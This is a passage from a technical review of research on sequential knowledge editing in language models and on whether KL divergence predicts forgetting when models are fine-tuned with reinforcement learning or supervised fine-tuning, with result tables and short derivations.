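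Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the growth with a short calculation. Take ROME's rule with $C$ equal to the identity. The edit removes the part of $W$ that responds to the direction of $k$ and writes a new part in its place. The old part has squared norm $\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2/\|k\|^2$ and the new one $\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2/\|k\|^2$, and the rest of the matrix is orthogonal to both. Therefore

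$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In their measurements, the squared lengths of both values rose roughly in line with $\|W\|^2$, and the new value's rose faster. A larger matrix leads to longer target values, which enlarge the matrix further, so the growth is roughly exponential. If each edit multiplied the squared norm by 1.001, the norm would be ten times its original size after about 4,600 edits.

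Gupta and colleagues suggest that large weights do harm because each layer adds its output to that of the other layers, so a layer with large weights dominates the total. This makes the model more likely to produce the newest fact, but damages abilities that depend on the other layers. The second step of the procedure makes the problem worse because it continues long after the new answer has become the most probable one. Llama-3-8B gives facts from its original training an average probability of 49%, but it gives edited facts 77% after MEMIT and 99% after EMMET, a batch version of ROME. Stopping as soon as the new answer is the most probable one lowers these figures to 41% and 61%, and delays the loss of general ability under MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues combined this early stopping with a penalty on the matrix norm, a method they call ENCORE, and made 10,000 edits without losing performance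 on their general benchmarks.

### Does the norm give a warning?

The norm's rise alongside falling scores is weak evidence by itself that one causes the other, because anything that accumulates with each edit, including the number of edits, will correlate with the decline. Liu, Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening. Their method, norm-anchor scaling, rescales each target value to the average length it would have in the unedited model, without changing its direction. They then edited Llama-3-8B one fact at a time and recorded the first checkpoint at which a combined score for success, paraphrases and locality fell to 60 or below.

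| Editing method | Edits before collapse | With norm anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | None by the end of 20,877 edits |

PRUNE and RECT are variants of MEMIT with extra limits on the update. On GLUE-style tasks, scores for all four methods without anchoring fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. AlphaEdit with anchoring kept most of its performance to the end, but declined noticeably on one paraphrase task. In tests of 1,000 separate single edits, anchoring left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one point, so it did not work by weakening the edits.

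So the growth of the norm is very probably a cause of the collapse, and a developer can monitor it without running any prompts. But it isn't the only cause, since MEMIT still failed at 1,500 edits with its growth under control. There is also no universal danger level, since models were damaged both when the norm doubled under AlphaEdit and when it rose tenfold under MEMIT. A developer has to calibrate the warning for one method on one model, by running a trial sequence of edits until the model breaks and noting how large the matrices were when the scores began to fall.

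An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the calibration doesn't transfer. They decomposed the weight matrices of Llama-3-8B into singular directions, the independent input–output channels of a matrix ordered by strength, and split these into ten groups. They then added random noise of the same norm to each group in turn. Noise in the strongest directions sharply reduced GLUE scores, while noise in the weakest had little or no effect. Size may be informative within one editing sequence because successive edits come from the same procedure in the same layers, but a different editing method can make a change of the same size where it does no harm.

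They also tracked how similar the strongest directions remained to the original model's. In their MEMIT run, this similarity dropped sharply only after about round 15, but the behavioural scores had been falling since round 10, so a developer who waited for the sharp drop would have acted too late. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is a behavioural alternative that takes little compute. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites earlier work showing that perplexity detects collapse effectively.

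The old-versus-new score is also a poor warning of damage because a model that has lost all its knowledge still prefers the old answer about half the time. After the full CounterFact sequence, Llama-3-8B under MEMIT scored 49.05% on locality and 50.95% on the edits themselves. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model ignored the subject of the question and simply preferred one of the two words. On ZsRE, where the model had to produce the answer, its locality score was 0.22%.

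### Weighting the penalty by Fisher information

If direction matters as well as size, an editing method could penalise movement more heavily in sensitive weights. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining why AlphaEdit lasts longer than MEMIT. AlphaEdit's projection away from background keys was nearly the identity, and switching it off changed little. The strength of its ordinary penalty on update size mattered far more. With a very weak penalty, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the sequence of edits and performance collapsed.

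FisherEdit replaces that uniform penalty with $\lambda\sum_{ij} F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2$, where $F$ is the diagonal empirical Fisher matrix. This is again the small-edit approximation to KL, up to a constant and with the off-diagonal terms dropped. $F$ is computed from 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After 1,000 edits, the order of the weights by Fisher value was much the same as before (Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.90), so computing $F$ once before editing can be enough for a sequence of that length.

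In the main run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 75.7% on CounterFact locality, against 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% for FisherEdit with all Fisher weights set to one. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AlphaEdit on three random orderings of the edits, the two methods scored almost the same, 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit, though FisherEdit still led by 2.5 points on paraphrases of the edited facts. They ran the comparison with uniform weights on only one ordering. All these locality figures come from the old-versus-new score, which changed very little for this model in the $\lambda$ experiment.

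The perplexity results on Wikipedia text are more encouraging. FisherEdit's perplexity rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, while AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE showed larger increases. The Fisher matrix was estimated from MMLU questions, so some of the protection seems to carry over to other inputs. But the experiments test the matrix only as a penalty. They do not test whether a Fisher-weighted distance would predict which editing method does the most damage.

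### Editing moral judgements

Changing a fact such as a capital city is very different from changing a model's values. Ripa and Davies (2026) come closer in *CounterMoral*, with over 1,200 edits to short moral judgements that GPT-4 helped to write. One edit replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity" as what cheating on an exam illustrates. They tested ROME, single-layer fine-tuning and LoRA on GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model from 2019. They also tested two methods that leave the base model's weights unchanged. SERAC routes relevant prompts to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the new judgement in the prompt.

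Their first locality score checked whether the model's answers to ten neighbouring prompts per edit stayed identical. Every method scored perfectly, so they replaced this score with the average absolute change in the judgement's probability, where lower is better.

| Method | New judgement on the edited prompt | Same action, reworded | Probability change on neighbouring prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
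| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.0027 |

IKE had the largest side effect in the table, even though its parameter distance was zero. ROME had a low side effect, but it also scored only 0.27 on rewordings. Its edit depends on the key for one particular phrase, so it hardly affects other descriptions of the same action, let alone different actions. Such narrow locality is a defect for a developer who wants to change a value rather than a sentence.

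All the changes on neighbouring prompts look tiny, but Ripa and Davies say that their locality test is limited. Absolute differences are hard to interpret when the word was already unlikely. If the probability of a judgement rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the judgement has become ten times as likely, but the score increases by only 0.0009, which is LoRA's average. KL or a ratio of probabilities would show such a change more clearly. The prompts are also all short sentences for the model to complete, so they can't show whether a model that now describes cheating as creative would also be more willing to help a student cheat.

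## A direct comparison of the measures on a small image classifier

The fact-editing experiments compared two or three measures at a time. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., ICLR 2026) computed nine on the same set of retrained networks and tested how well each predicted forgetting. This took thousands of retrained networks, so the experiment used a very small image classifier.

### Even or odd

The network has three layers and about 536,000 weights. It takes a 28 by 28 greyscale image, plus a number that marks which of two tasks the image belongs to, and returns a probability for each of ten labels. One task uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other uses FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on 500 images from each. They then retrained it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on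 the clothing.

In the digit task, ParityMNIST, the network sees a picture of a digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 6. A network can divide its probability among those five labels in any proportions and still be perfectly accurate. Language tasks are similar, since many different texts can answer one question. In the first round of training, the researchers drew each digit's label at random from the five correct ones, so the starting network should have spread its probability fairly evenly among them.

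They retrained it in five ways:

- RL with GRPO, a method that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same input, with a reward for correct parity
- The same, with a KL penalty of 0.1
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
- SFT with even digits randomly labelled 0 or 4, and odd digits 1 or 5
- SFT on the labelling that stays closest to the starting network in KL

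For each method, they tried 15 learning rates between 0.000003 and 0.001, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data. This gave about 500 networks per method, including the checkpoints saved during training.

Equally correct solutions can be far apart. Suppose the starting network, when shown an even digit, assigns a probability of 18% to each even label and 2% to each odd one, and that after retraining it assigns 0.1% to each label the new solution doesn't use.

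| Solution after retraining | Correct parity | Forward KL, nats | Reverse KL, nats | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always 0 | 99.5% | 3.73 | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 99.5% | 2.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| All five even labels, equally often | 99.5% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and it cannot exceed 1. Forward KL has no upper bound, and it keeps rising as retraining makes labels that the starting network assigned probability to less likely.

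### How well each measure predicted forgetting

For each measure, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from the measure's value, and reported $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the forgetting of network $i$, $\hat f_i$ is the curve's prediction and $\bar f$ is the mean forgetting over all networks. An $R^2$ of 1 means the curve predicts every network exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting $\bar f$ for every network.

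| Measure | Inputs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | New task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | New task | 0.93 |
| Total variation | New task | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | New task | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance between weights | Old task | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | None | 0.58 |
| L1 norm of the weight change | None | 0.34 |
| L2 distance between activations | Not stated | 0.55 |
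| L1 distance between activations | Not stated | 0.52 |

The reported uncertainties are 0.01 or 0.02. The square root of $1 - R^2$ gives the typical error relative to the spread in forgetting, which is 20% for forward KL, 26% for reverse KL, 65% for Fisher-weighted distance and 81% for the L1 norm. The two directions of KL therefore differ much less from each other than from any measure computed from the weights.

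One curve has to fit all the training methods together, so a measure that tracks forgetting well within each method still scores low if the methods lie on separate curves. This happened with the activations. RL and SFT fell on a single curve when the measure was forward KL. The two arbitrary SFT labellings did too, although they caused different amounts of forgetting at the same accuracy on the digits.

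The choice of a quadratic curve also affects the scores, because a measure could put every network in the right order and still score badly if a quadratic fits its relationship to forgetting poorly. This is a particular risk for squared distances between weights, since the highest learning rate is 333 times the lowest and squaring a range that wide gives a factor of about 100,000. A rank correlation would show how much of the gap comes from the shape of the curve, but the table doesn't include one. The table also leaves out the plain Euclidean norm, so it can't show what the Fisher weighting adds. The spectral norm, which needs no data, did equally well.

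The wide range of learning rates also makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach. Many of the networks had barely changed and others had changed a great deal. Telling those apart is easier than ranking two similar edits, which is what a developer usually needs to do.

### Does lowering the KL reduce forgetting?

As with the growing norms in fact editing, correlation alone can't show that KL matters, so Shenfeld and colleagues ran two experiments in which they changed what the network learned.

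In the first, they calculated the perfectly accurate labelling with the smallest KL from the starting network. The solution is to take the starting network's probabilities for an image, delete the labels with the wrong parity, and scale up the rest to add to 100%. They state the problem in forward KL, which is infinite for any labelling that never uses a wrong label. If the wrong labels keep a tiny fixed share, the best division of the remainder is the same for forward and reverse KL. SFT normally forgets more than RL, but if KL determines forgetting, SFT on these labels should forget less. It did, and it had the best trade-off between digits and clothing of all five methods.

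In the second experiment, one network was trained with RL, and another was then trained with SFT on the first network's outputs. The second network matched the first on both tasks to within noise, so SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs can cause as little forgetting as RL itself.

Together, the experiments make it very unlikely that the RL algorithm protects the old task through anything other than the answers it leads to. They are weaker evidence that KL itself is the cause. Labels close to what the network already outputs produce small gradients, so the minimum-KL labelling probably also reduced the weight change, the activation change and the shift in outputs on clothing. A stricter test would hold the weight change fixed and vary only the KL, or the reverse.

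For each training step, the researchers measured the KL change on digits and the cosine similarity between the weight update and the direction that most quickly increases the loss on clothing. The two were strongly correlated, so steps that changed the digit outputs more also tended to point more directly towards forgetting clothing. This isn't just due to longer steps causing more forgetting, because cosine similarity ignores length.

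### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before an update, and let $S$ be the set of correct answers. Sample from the model, throw away the wrong answers, and the ones that remain have the distribution $p(y \mid S) = p(y)/p(S)$. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

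The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. So rejection sampling gives the perfectly accurate distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the model. That minimum is $-\log p(S)$, or 0.105 nats for a model that is right 90% of the time.

Policy gradient is the basic method behind GRPO. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each step follows the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$, averaged over the model's own correct answers. This is a step of SFT on the output of rejection sampling, and the model samples new answers before the next step. Ordinary SFT trains on answers that need not come from the model. In a language-model experiment, an RL method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO, so the effect seems to come from sampling the model's own answers rather than from penalising its mistakes.

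Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these two operations leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The proof assumes that the possible models form an exponential family and that each fitting step is close enough to exact. They say that neural networks don't in general meet the first condition, and they offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

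The second condition matters too. For example, an input might have two correct answers, with probabilities of 60% and 30%, and one wrong answer at 10%, with training free to adjust all three scores. The perfectly accurate solution closest to the original model keeps the probabilities of the two correct answers at a ratio of 2 to 1. But exact policy-gradient steps raise each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio grows to about 4 to 1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time. The reverse KL is then 0.11 nats, against 0.07 for the closest solution with the same accuracy. RL stays near the minimum without reaching it, which may partly explain why SFT on the minimum-KL labels did better.

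### Sparse updates and rounding

Another explanation for RL's mild side effects was that it changes only a small fraction of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported such sparse updates in 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw them, but traced them to bfloat16, a number format common in training that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if the weights are stored in this format, any single update smaller than half that gap is lost to rounding. RL makes many updates this small.

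Repeating the training in float32, a more precise format, produced models that performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. A count of changed weights can therefore reflect the number format more than the edit. The weight changes also had full rank under every algorithm. The table of results gives no $R^2$ for sparsity or rank.

### Why the Fisher-weighted distance did poorly

The Fisher distance's low score is the most surprising result in the table. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so for small edits the distance approximates the KL on the clothing images. That should have given it an advantage over a KL measured on digits. They do not explain the low score, but the formula suggests some likely reasons.

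The first is the size of the steps. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, bound the error of the quadratic formula by a term that grows with the cube of the edit's length. The error can also go in either direction. Consider a yes-or-no output whose score falls by 6:

| Probability of "yes" before | After | Fisher formula, nats | True forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 4.50 | 2.31 |
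| 99% | 20% | 0.18 | 1.55 |

The formula makes the first change look 25 times as large as the second, when it is only 1.5 times as large. The Fisher matrix is close to zero where the network is confident before the edit, and a network trained repeatedly on 500 clothing images is probably confident about many of them. A large edit can change those answers while adding little to the formula's estimate.

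The full matrix would also have had almost 300 billion entries, even for this network. The code that the company Sakana AI published for replicating the experiment keeps only the diagonal, and Shenfeld and colleagues may well have done the same. Keeping only the diagonal ignores how weights act together. Even the exact KL on clothing would not have predicted accuracy perfectly, because accuracy changes only when the model's top label changes.

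A Fisher-weighted distance can work better under gentler conditions. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on selected subsets of a dataset, with limits of varying strictness on the Fisher-weighted distance. The rank correlation between that distance and the KL on held-out prompts from the same reference task was 0.97 when they trained on medical questions and 0.67 when they trained on supportive conversations. They kept the leading directions of the matrix instead of its diagonal, and they predicted KL, which the formula is meant to approximate, rather than a loss of accuracy. They warn that the approximation might fail for RL, where the accumulated update can grow large.

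The 0.58 is a fair score for this distance as a predictor of accuracy loss across a very wide range of edits. It doesn't show that sensitivity to the old task is unimportant. The most useful addition to the table would be KL on the clothing images. Shenfeld and colleagues leave out the old task because a large model has a practically endless list of earlier tasks, but this classifier had only one. Sakana AI's code computes every input-dependent measure on both tasks, which would separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the inputs.

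### How can digits predict clothing?

Forward KL on digits does not directly measure anything about clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that they have no mechanistic account of why it predicts forgetting. One possible reason is that the network uses the same ten outputs for both tasks. In FashionMNIST, label 0 means T-shirt and label 1 means trousers. If SFT labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, it lowers the other eight outputs on every training image, and since the tasks share nearly all their weights, those outputs probably fall on clothing images too. The minimum-KL labelling uses all ten outputs about equally, so it does not create this bias. KL on digits would then be measuring the same bias that harms the old task. Repeating the experiment with separate outputs for clothing would test this explanation.

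Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, derive a related mechanism in a model simple enough to solve. Their model chooses between two meanings, each of which it can express in $M$ equivalent ways, such as "4" and "four". The score of each expression is a linear function of the input and splits into a part for the meaning and a part for the style. On any given input, SFT and RL push the meaning in the same direction. They differ in style. If the model starts with no preference among equivalent expressions, exact policy gradients never create one. SFT copies the teacher's preferences. On average, its first step moves the style weights for expression $a$ by

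$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\mu,$$

plus a component along the direction that separates the two meanings. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher uses $a$ when its meaning is correct, and $\mu$ is the average input of the new task. The favoured expression therefore gains score on any input that resembles the new task's average, including inputs from the old task, and there it can beat an expression with the right meaning.

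In the worked example, the teacher used one expression 99% of the time for one meaning and had no preference for the other. SFT raised the error on the old task from zero to 13.4%, even though every label was correct, while RL kept it at zero. This result requires an even spread at the start, and ParityMNIST begins close to one because the first round used random labels. When RL uses sampled answers instead of exact gradients, it also picks up some accidental style preferences, which shrink with more samples per input.

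The same example also shows that forgetting does not always rise with KL. As SFT continued, the error on the old task fell back to 1.25%, and Liang and colleagues prove that with small enough steps it eventually returns to zero. The probability of a wrong meaning on the new task also goes to zero. Because the starting model gave wrong meanings some probability, forward KL on the new task must grow without limit while forgetting disappears. So no single rising curve of forgetting against KL can fit both the initial forgetting and the recovery. The recovery depends on the two tasks sharing one rule. The digit and clothing tasks do not share one, but a new task for a language model may well share rules with its old ones. The link is looser in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues' $R^2$ drops to 0.71, and both *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context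 Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) report weaker or inconsistent correlations.

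## Does KL divergence predict forgetting in language models?

In the image classifier, which had ten outputs and one old task, KL on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly. A language model has a practically unlimited number of possible outputs and old tasks. In experiments so far, KL still predicts forgetting when researchers compare RL with SFT, whose effects differ greatly, but it mostly fails to do so when they compare different kinds of SFT.

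### Training Qwen on maths, chemistry and tool use

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For SFT, the maths and chemistry answers came from two other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and they kept only answers that reached the right result. They searched over settings such as learning rate and batch size, with 80 possible combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

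RL raised accuracy on each new task and barely changed scores on the old benchmarks. SFT lowered those scores, most of all after training on maths, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. With SFT on chemistry, the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen showed the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and old benchmark scores as the 3B version.

A quadratic curve predicting forgetting from forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71 for language models, against 0.96 for the classifier. Its typical error is 54% of the spread in forgetting, compared with 20% for the classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the residuals average zero. But the residuals of any least-squares polynomial with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show whether the scatter comes from noise or from a second cause of forgetting. Residuals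 that averaged zero separately for RL and for SFT would be better evidence of noise.

Much of the fit may also come from the gap between the two methods. RL trained Qwen on its own answers and produced little KL and little forgetting, while SFT trained it on other models' answers and produced more of both. Two clusters like these can give a high $R^2$ even if KL does not predict which runs within either cluster forget more.

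### Eighteen results from Princeton

*Retaining by Doing* contains enough data to check whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. Its researchers trained small Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They used three methods: RL with GRPO, SFT on answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and "Self-SFT" on correct answers written by the starting model. They measured forgetting as the average loss of accuracy on tasks they did not train on, which included mathematics and two safety datasets. They estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task.

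| Model and method | IFEval: KL | Points lost | MMLU: KL | Points lost | Countdown: KL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RL | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
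| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, RL | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Across these 18 results, the Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit on KL accounts for about 27% of the variance in forgetting. Whether a run used RL or SFT accounts for 53%.

The pooled figure understates how well KL predicts forgetting within each task, because the three tasks have very different KL scales. A KL of 1,254.7 is implausibly large for a single token, so these values are probably totals over whole responses, which would make them grow with response length. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though from only six results each. But no single KL threshold works for every task, because the scales differ. Llama lost nothing after RL on Countdown, with a KL of 70.6, but lost 26 points after SFT on IFEval, with a KL of 61.1.

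In every column, RL has a lower KL and less forgetting than either kind of SFT. But between SFT and Self-SFT, the run with the lower KL had less forgetting in only two of the six comparisons, so a developer using KL to choose between them would have chosen wrongly in the other four. Some of those differences are small, such as 24.2 against 25.3 points, and 100 examples give a noisy estimate of KL. The Qwen result on Countdown is harder to dismiss, because the run with slightly lower KL lost ten points more.

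Self-SFT trains a model on its own answers, keeping only the correct ones. This filtering is rejection sampling, so in principle the data stays as close to the original model as accurate answers can. Yet the trained models moved far from where they started and forgot a great deal, so closeness has to be measured on the trained model, not inferred from the data. The training data had at most five answers per prompt, and the models went through it twice, so they may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them.

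When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached the same accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy, even with more epochs.

### Six ways of learning from documents

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* does not use RL. The researchers wanted chat models to absorb new documents, a task with no obvious reward. One collection had 5,000 invented news stories that contradict what the model knows, and the other had 3,226 biomedical documents. They compared methods including ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, a KL penalty, and training on documents that the model had rewritten in its own words. For two models, they correlated the per-token KL on the training documents with the loss on instruction following and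 on difficult maths problems.

| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to differ reliably from zero, and none does. A rough 95% interval for the −0.55 correlation runs from −0.94 to 0.47, which excludes 0.84, the correlation that an $R^2$ of 0.71 would imply for a straight line. The biomedical results therefore count against a strong positive link between KL and forgetting in that setting, but they don't establish that more KL means less forgetting.

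Biomedical training also did less damage, so there was less variation for KL to explain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the biomedical data left Llama's instruction-following score at 85.25%. Training on the rewritten documents, which should have been closer to the model's own style, lowered it to 75.30%.

A single KL value also doesn't show which ability will suffer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories cut Qwen-2.5-7B's maths score from 49.9% to 24.5%, but lowered its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, only from 53.7% to 52.3%. The researchers found that improvement during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, was a better guide. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 for three models, and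 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

Both quantities include the post-trained model's score, so measurement noise in that score inflates the correlation. But the gains in instruction following, maths and code were between 16 and 70 points, too large for noise to explain much. Anyone with the raw and post-trained models can run this check before making an edit.

### New-task or old-task inputs?

All these studies measured KL on the new task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that these are the wrong inputs, because forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old tasks. They prove a limit on that change. Let $B$ be the range of possible scores on an old task, $H$ the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ the average per-token forward KL on the old task's prompts, along responses from the old model. Then

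$$|\text{change in average score}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}.$$

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to whole responses, averages over prompts, and uses the chain rule to replace the KL of a response with $H$ times the per-token mean.

The limit is loose for long responses. With scores between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, an average KL of 0.0001 nats per token allows a change of up to 22 percentage points, and at 0.002 nats or more the limit rules out nothing. A small KL on old prompts guarantees little forgetting, but a large KL may reflect only new phrasing.

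Luo and colleagues add that KL on the new task can stand in for $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ only if the two sets of inputs are sufficiently alike. A simple calculation shows how alike they would have to be for a guarantee. Suppose no prompt is more than $M$ times as common in the old task as in the new one. Then, with $P$ for the frequency of each prompt,

$$\sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x \;\le\; M\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x.$$

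If one old prompt never occurs in the new task, no finite $M$ exists. Maths problems and requests for medical advice share almost no prompts, so there is no purely mathematical reason to expect KL measured on one to predict behaviour on the other.

Their experiments train Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence, from medical images to financial charts. The table compares average accuracy on each task right after training on it with average accuracy at the end of the sequence. Their own method, CPO, penalises changes to the weights that earlier tasks had changed most.

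| Method | 4B: just after training | 4B: at the end | Loss | 2B: just after training | 2B: at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 | 57.5% | 35.3% | 22.2 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 | 65.3% | 53.8% | 11.5 |

RL clearly causes forgetting here, though about half as much as SFT. Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty on the current task limits learning without reliably improving retention. That conclusion fits the 2B model, which learned less and so had less to forget. On the 4B model, however, the penalty cut forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5 and reduced new learning by less than one point, which is modest evidence that limiting KL on new inputs can protect old ones. CPO led to by far the least forgetting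 at 4B, but at 2B it led to as much as plain GRPO.

These results don't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, who used no KL penalty in their RL runs. They claim that KL measured after training predicts forgetting, which can be true even if penalizing KL during training doesn't reduce forgetting.

Luo and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, using prompts from each task and responses from the model saved after training on that task. Training with CPO led to a much lower KL than training with GSPO, another RL method, and it also caused far less forgetting in the 4B and 8B models. This fits the theorem, but it compares only two methods. None of these studies computed KL on both new and old inputs for the same set of language models and checked which of the two predicted forgetting better. A few dozen existing models would be enough for that experiment.

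A large model has too many earlier tasks for a developer to measure KL on all of them. Luo and colleagues raise a related problem, that old data is often unavailable, and they designed CPO to work without it. But a developer rarely needs to cover every task. Measuring KL requires no correct answers, so a few hundred prompts from ordinary use can give a reasonable estimate for that use. For a behaviour that matters but seldom comes up, such as refusing dangerous requests, the developer can write the prompts.

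### When the training target leaves out the old behaviour

Some theorists attribute the difference between SFT and RL to the direction of KL that each minimises. In this usage, which differs from the one above, KL compares the model in training with its training target, and "forward" means that the target comes first.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that produces old-style responses with probability $\beta$ and new-style ones otherwise. SFT on new data alone minimises the forward KL from the new responses to the model. If the two styles never overlap and the model already writes the new style perfectly, this KL equals $-\log(1-\beta)$, which is smallest at $\beta = 0$. Ideal training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even though the model could represent both. For RL, they assume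 training minimises the reverse KL to a target in which old responses have a share $\alpha$. The minimum is then at $\beta = \alpha$, so the old behaviour survives.

The comparison changes both the KL direction and the target, and the target accounts for most of the difference. The paper shows that SFT on data containing a share $\lambda$ of old examples ends at $\beta = \lambda$. Reverse KL is also smallest at $\beta = 0$ when the target contains no old responses. The theory therefore gives a good reason to mix old examples into SFT data, but a weaker reason to credit reverse KL itself with reducing forgetting.

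A KL penalty doesn't fully explain why RL forgets less in practice. The penalty puts the original model's behaviour into RL's target, but *Retaining by Doing* found that GRPO without it forgot roughly as little in most settings. The exception was Llama models trained on instruction following.

The direction of KL divergence matters more to the path that training takes. *Retaining by Doing* simulates this with bell curves on a line and measures forgetting as lost overlap with the old curve. When the model was a single curve that had to move to the new task, training with reverse KL lost slightly more overlap than training with forward KL, 0.70 against 0.64. When the model had a second curve that could move instead, the loss was 0.12 with forward KL and almost nothing with reverse KL. But when that second curve started further from the new task, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. An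 RL edit may therefore cause more forgetting if it trains behaviour very unlike what the model already does.

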